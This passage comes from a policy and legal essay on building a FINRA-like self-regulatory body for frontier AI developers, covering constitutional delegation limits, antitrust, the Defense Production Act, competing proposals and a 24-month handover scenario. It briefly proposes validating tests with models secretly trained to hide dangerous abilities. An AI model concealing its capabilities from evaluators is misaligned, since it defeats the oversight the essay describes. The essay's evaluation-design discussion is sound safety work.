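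FINRA has a similar problem with expulsion, its harshest penalty. A Cato Institute essay describes how FINRA tried to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled preliminarily that FINRA probably could not do this before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion closes a broker's business, so winning an appeal a year later would be of little use.

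Challengers keep finding new arguments. In October 2026, a horse trainer accused of using banned substances asked a Florida court to cancel his punishment, partly because he had not had a jury trial (Minsky, 2026, *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions*). The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that even the SEC must go before a jury to fine someone for fraud. An AI body that fines developers could expect the same objection.

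### What the supervisor must be able to do

Judging by these cases, the agency above an AI body would need to approve every rule before it binds anyone, as the coal commission did. It would also need the power to review penalties afresh, and to do so before they take effect if they would shut a company out of the market. If the body blocked a model and the developer could appeal only afterwards, a three-month appeal could use up most of the model's lead over its competitors, so a court might well treat the block as it treated Alpine's expulsion.

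Thomas notes that some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to edit the body's rules, though the SEC rarely edits FINRA's. Under that requirement, even the electricity industry's NERC could be open to challenge, because FERC cannot write NERC's standards.

The Fifth Circuit's view is even stricter. A cautious legislature could satisfy it by letting the private body test models and recommend penalties, while the agency issued the subpoenas and fines. The body would then be more like a technical contractor than like FINRA. Companies might be more candid with it because it could not punish them, but enforcement would be slower because it could not decide cases itself.

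All these powers require an agency that understands AI. Without staff who can judge a test, the agency can only approve it on trust, but the government's shortage of such staff was a main reason for using an industry body. *Consumers' Research* suggests that courts will not look closely at how carefully an agency exercises its judgement, so supervision by an understaffed agency might be lawful even if it is useless.

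The supervisor will also answer to the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court ruled against the laws that protected the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality* (Somin, 2026) raises the possibility that the agencies themselves are now unlawful, since Congress meant them to be independent. That would be an extreme result, but the possibility is one reason to put an AI supervisor in an ordinary department. Thomas prefers the Commerce Department, where CAISI already works, and relies on the private body's board for independence.

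### When competitors agree on safety

American antitrust law bars agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against any harm to competition, so developers can probably lawfully agree on how to test a model for knowledge of biological weapons. An agreement to wait three months before training the next model is much riskier, because it resembles manufacturers agreeing to produce less.

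A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978, a society of professional engineers told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies can also use safety standards to block rivals' products. Steel companies once recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring, and in 1988 the Court held that antitrust law applied to their conduct.

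Amodei raised the problem in September 2026, when he called for slower AI development. He wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his plan within hours.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The regulation would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let existing ones stop competing with each other. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but the administration later took a similar line. In October, when companies were asking Congress and regulators for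 a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, Law360 ran the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics on the left agreed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

Ferguson's objection is strong against a private agreement on the pace of development, but much weaker against a body that any developer can join and that publishes its standards. Such a body may not need an antitrust waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Google and Anthropic. Several experts pointed out that the antitrust agencies had already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks developers have more legal room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

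Anything beyond this probably needs a law. If a statute sets a waiting period, developers who observe it are obeying the government and don't need to agree with each other. Government supervision can also protect a private body's own rules from antitrust challenges. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions without breaking antitrust law, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of those rates. The agency supervision that makes it constitutional to delegate powers to a private body may therefore also solve much of the antitrust problem.

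### The Defense Production Act as a temporary shield

Thomas suggests a way to begin without Congress. Under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competing companies. Developers could use one to form an early version of the SRO, write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the approved standards.

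Before an agreement under the Act can take effect, an official must find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The government supervises the companies' meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In return, companies have a legal defence if they are sued for what they did under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

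Cyberattacks and biological weapons are easy to link to national defence, but a chatbot that harms children would be harder to link. The agreement also would not bind anyone who stayed out, and it would need approval from officials in the administration that called the exemption "moat-digging". The Act is therefore plausible legal protection for joint testing, but poor protection for a joint slowdown while those officials remain in office.

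### One supervised body or several licensed ones

Thomas wants one compulsory body, while Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, wants several private bodies that compete for developers. A government commission would license the bodies, and a developer could join one or none. A developer that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. The table shows how each system would work for a developer.

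| Step | Thomas | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Compulsory for American developers with a model above a size threshold | Voluntary |
| Writing the standard | The body's staff draft it, its board adopts it and the agency approves it | Each licensed body writes its own |
| If no good standard appears | The agency sets a deadline, then writes the rule itself | The developer can choose another body or rely on the ordinary courts |
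| Checking the developer | Examinations from training to use after release, and tests that even internal models must pass | A yearly audit by the body it chose |
| If the developer fails | A chance to fix the problem, then a hearing, with appeals to the board, the agency and a court | It loses its protection from lawsuits but can still release the model |
| If the body fails | The agency can penalise it or enforce the rules directly | The commission revokes its licence, and every developer it certified loses protection |

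Under Thomas's plan, independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, much as FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Only the board could remove a member. A new member would need majority support from both groups, which should produce members whom developers respect but would also let the industry members block a candidate they expect to be strict.

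In electricity regulation, members who dislike a rule can benefit from delaying it. The deadline for writing rules corrects this weakness, because the agency can write the rule itself if the deadline is missed. Thomas would guard against a political supervisor by limiting the subjects on which it can edit rules, requiring it to give reasons, and letting courts review its decisions.

Membership would begin with developers of models trained on at least 10^26 operations. Thomas admits that this threshold measures the scale of training, not what a model can do, so a developer with efficient methods could stay below it. The supervisor could change the threshold and add individual companies that had organized their business to avoid it.

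Ball's plan raises fewer constitutional doubts because nobody has to join. A state could also adopt it, because the federal doctrine does not restrict state legislatures. Some state courts apply their own versions, however, and in 1997 Texas's highest court used one against a private foundation that taxed cotton growers to fight the boll weevil. Under Ball's plan, victims of misuse would lose the right to sue a certified developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Those victims have not opted in, and a court might ask why a private body's certificate should defeat their claims.

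The legal protection Ball offers as a reward is worth more to developers the more they fear lawsuits. A developer that expects misuse claims to cost it $50 million a year would accept up to $50 million a year in extra safety work in exchange for protection from them. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what customers do, the protection is worth little and few will join. Ball's plan works best where liability law is already strict or at least unpredictable. Ball would also consider limiting the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage, which would leave developers with a reason to prevent the worst ones.

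Competition between the bodies could produce better tests, or it could lead developers to seek out the most lenient body. Ball argues that a lenient body puts all its customers at risk, because if one developer causes a disaster, the others could lose their protection from lawsuits. This might deter careful companies from joining a lax body. But there are so few frontier developers that a single body might certify most of them, and the commission would hesitate to revoke that body's licence if doing so exposed nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

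### Objections to a FINRA for AI

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that Congress cannot copy FINRA because FINRA is unconstitutional. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates federal officers and the Senate confirms them, although Congress may let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint the less senior ones. FINRA's officials enforce federal law, but nobody appointed them in any of these ways.

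So far, this is a minority view. Even the Fifth Circuit rejected it in the horseracing case, reasoning that the directors of a private body are not government officers. The Cato Institute makes a serious point in reply, that Congress should not be able to escape the Constitution by giving government power to a private company. If the Supreme Court agreed with Cato, Congress could have the commerce secretary appoint the AI body's board. But then the president could probably have the board members dismissed, and Thomas's plan would lose its main protection against politics. Congress also could not name the first independent members in the statute, as Thomas suggests it might.

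The Cato Institute's essay on FINRA argues that self-regulation is attractive for its speed but becomes slower as a private body gains power, because the Constitution then requires more supervision. After the failures of the early decades, Congress gave the SEC much more control over the industry's rules in 1975. The essay predicts the same for AI, and prefers small private evaluators for separate dangers. One for cyberattacks might answer to the cybersecurity agency CISA, and one for biology to the health department. The government would make any decision to punish a developer or block a model, or would promptly review it before it took effect.

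NERC has been slow to set standards, which supports the worry about speed. But an AI law could copy FINRA's fast track for minor rule changes, letting the body update tests quickly, and require full review only for decisions that stop a release. One frontier model can be dangerous in several ways, so if the body were split by subject, a developer might have to satisfy three or four evaluators before a launch. A danger that fits none of their subjects could also go unexamined.

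Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy worry more about money and access in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings were far too generous. The article therefore argues that no AI company's money should influence the definition of "safe". Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but independent institutions would do the evaluations. The article also proposes that a company commit to funding and to giving access to its models, including internal ones, in a single multi-year agreement, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either.

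Thomas would reduce companies' influence with a levy on those that sell computing power. If they sold $200 billion of it in a year (an invented figure), a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million. That would pay for 100 engineers at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each and leave half for running tests. No developer could threaten to stop paying. But some of the largest computing providers, such as Google, also develop models, so the body would depend less on any one developer but still get some of its money from developers. The proposal to tie funding to access is easier to adopt and would help under either design.

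### How to write the handover

An industry-first body with a planned handover needs a rule for when its voluntary period ends. Nguyen and colleagues describe Hassabis's condition as the point when the process "has proven itself". The White House accord sets no condition. Vague wording lets everyone agree at the start, but any company that prefers voluntary rules can later argue that the body has not met the condition.

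A fixed date removes this argument. Companies know they will have to comply after, say, 24 months, so they gain less by leaving early. But the tests may not work by then, and the law would still force developers to pass them.

A law with a measurable trigger gives the body powers once an observable event occurs. For example, outside scientists could give the body 20 models secretly trained to hide a dangerous ability, and its tests could become compulsory once the body identified 18 of them. Another trigger could be a developer's refusal to hand over a model. Courts have long accepted laws that take effect when an official finds a certain fact. In 1939, the Supreme Court upheld a tobacco inspection law that applied only in markets where two-thirds of the growers had voted for it, because Congress had written the rule and the growers only decided whether it would apply. A vote by AI developers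 could therefore be a lawful trigger, but it would be a poor one if the purpose was to bind unwilling developers. The safest course is for the supervisor to make the finding and publish its evidence.

An expiry clause ends the voluntary arrangement, including any antitrust protection, on a set date unless someone acts. If nothing replaces the arrangement, a company that dislikes oversight only has to wait. But if direct regulation by an agency replaces it, companies have a strong reason to finish a workable private scheme before then, as the securities dealers did in the 1930s.

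These devices work better together. A law could set a date on which developers must start giving access and reporting incidents, since both are useful even if the science of testing is immature. It could wait to require developers to pass a test before release until the tests had found enough of the planted dangers. If a developer left early, the duty to give access could start sooner for everyone.

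### A 24-month example

Suppose five developers already run a voluntary body when Congress passes such a law. One of them, Developer D, leaves in month 10 because a test might delay its next launch. D releases a new model every four months, in months 12, 16, 20 and 24.

| Month | If all five stay | If D leaves in month 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The law names a supervisor and sets the date, triggers and antitrust protection | The same |
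| 3 | The body submits its rules on access, incidents and testing | The same |
| 6 | The supervisor approves them after public comment; members follow them voluntarily | The same |
| 10 | Testing continues | D refuses to hand over a model, and the supervisor gives it 30 days to reconsider |
| 11 | Testing continues | The supervisor finds that D has withdrawn and gives all five developers 90 days' notice |
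| 14 | Testing continues | Access and incident reporting become compulsory for all five |
| 18 | Outside scientists check the tests on 20 planted models | The same |
| 24 | Access and reporting become compulsory; tests also bind if they passed the check | Tests become compulsory if they passed the check |

With the trigger, D can release only one model, in month 12, without showing it to the body first. With only the fixed date, it could release three, in months 12, 16 and 20. Under a vague condition, there would be no limit on the number it could release. D's departure would also weaken the case that the process had "proven itself", so D could delay the handover by leaving. An expiry clause with no replacement arranged would be worse, because the body would lose its legal protection in month 24, after one of its largest members had already left.

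The trigger also gives the four developers that stay less reason to follow D out, because they have to put up with an untested competitor for four months instead of 14. Amodei made the underlying point in September when he wrote that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*).

D still gains something by leaving. If testing costs it $10 million a month, it saves $40 million by staying out until month 14, compared with $140 million if it could stay out until month 24. Congress could remove this gain with a late-joining fee of $40 million, but D might earn far more than that by launching its month-12 model on time. The supervisor could therefore also have the power to examine that model after its release.

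Companies could try to exploit the trigger. A developer that wanted its competitors bound sooner might leave to set it off, which would do little harm once the supervisor had approved the rules in month 6. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger might remain a member but hand over its models late or incomplete. The law should therefore define withdrawal by what a company does, so that missing an access deadline by 30 days counts as withdrawal even if the company still pays its fees.

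D would probably also sue. If its case came before the Fifth Circuit, the court might bar the private body from issuing subpoenas or fines. The statute could give the supervisor any power that a court denies to the body, so that the rules would still be enforced if a lawsuit succeeded. To be ready to take over, the supervisor needs staff and money from month 0, well before it expects to enforce anything.

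### Delegation in Britain and the European Union

British law poses far fewer obstacles. Parliament can give powers to a private body by ordinary statute, and no court can strike the statute down for doing so. A 1994 law on contracting out also lets regulators, with a minister's authorisation, pass some functions to outsiders for up to ten years and take them back at any time. Ofcom used it to give the ASA its role in broadcast advertising. The 1994 law does not cover powers to enter premises, seize documents or make regulations, so an AI body that needed those would need its own Act. The courts can still review how a private body uses public power, as a 1987 case about the panel that regulates company takeovers established.

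On delegation, EU law is closer to US law. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice ruled against letting private bodies run a compensation scheme for scrap metal. It held that the European authorities could delegate clearly defined executive tasks that they could supervise, but not broad discretion over policy. In 2014, the court allowed the EU's financial markets agency to ban certain trades in an emergency, partly because the law set tight conditions, but that agency is a public body. An industry body in Europe could probably draft standards and run tests for the AI Office, but the Commission would have to decide itself whether to fine a developer or withdraw its model.
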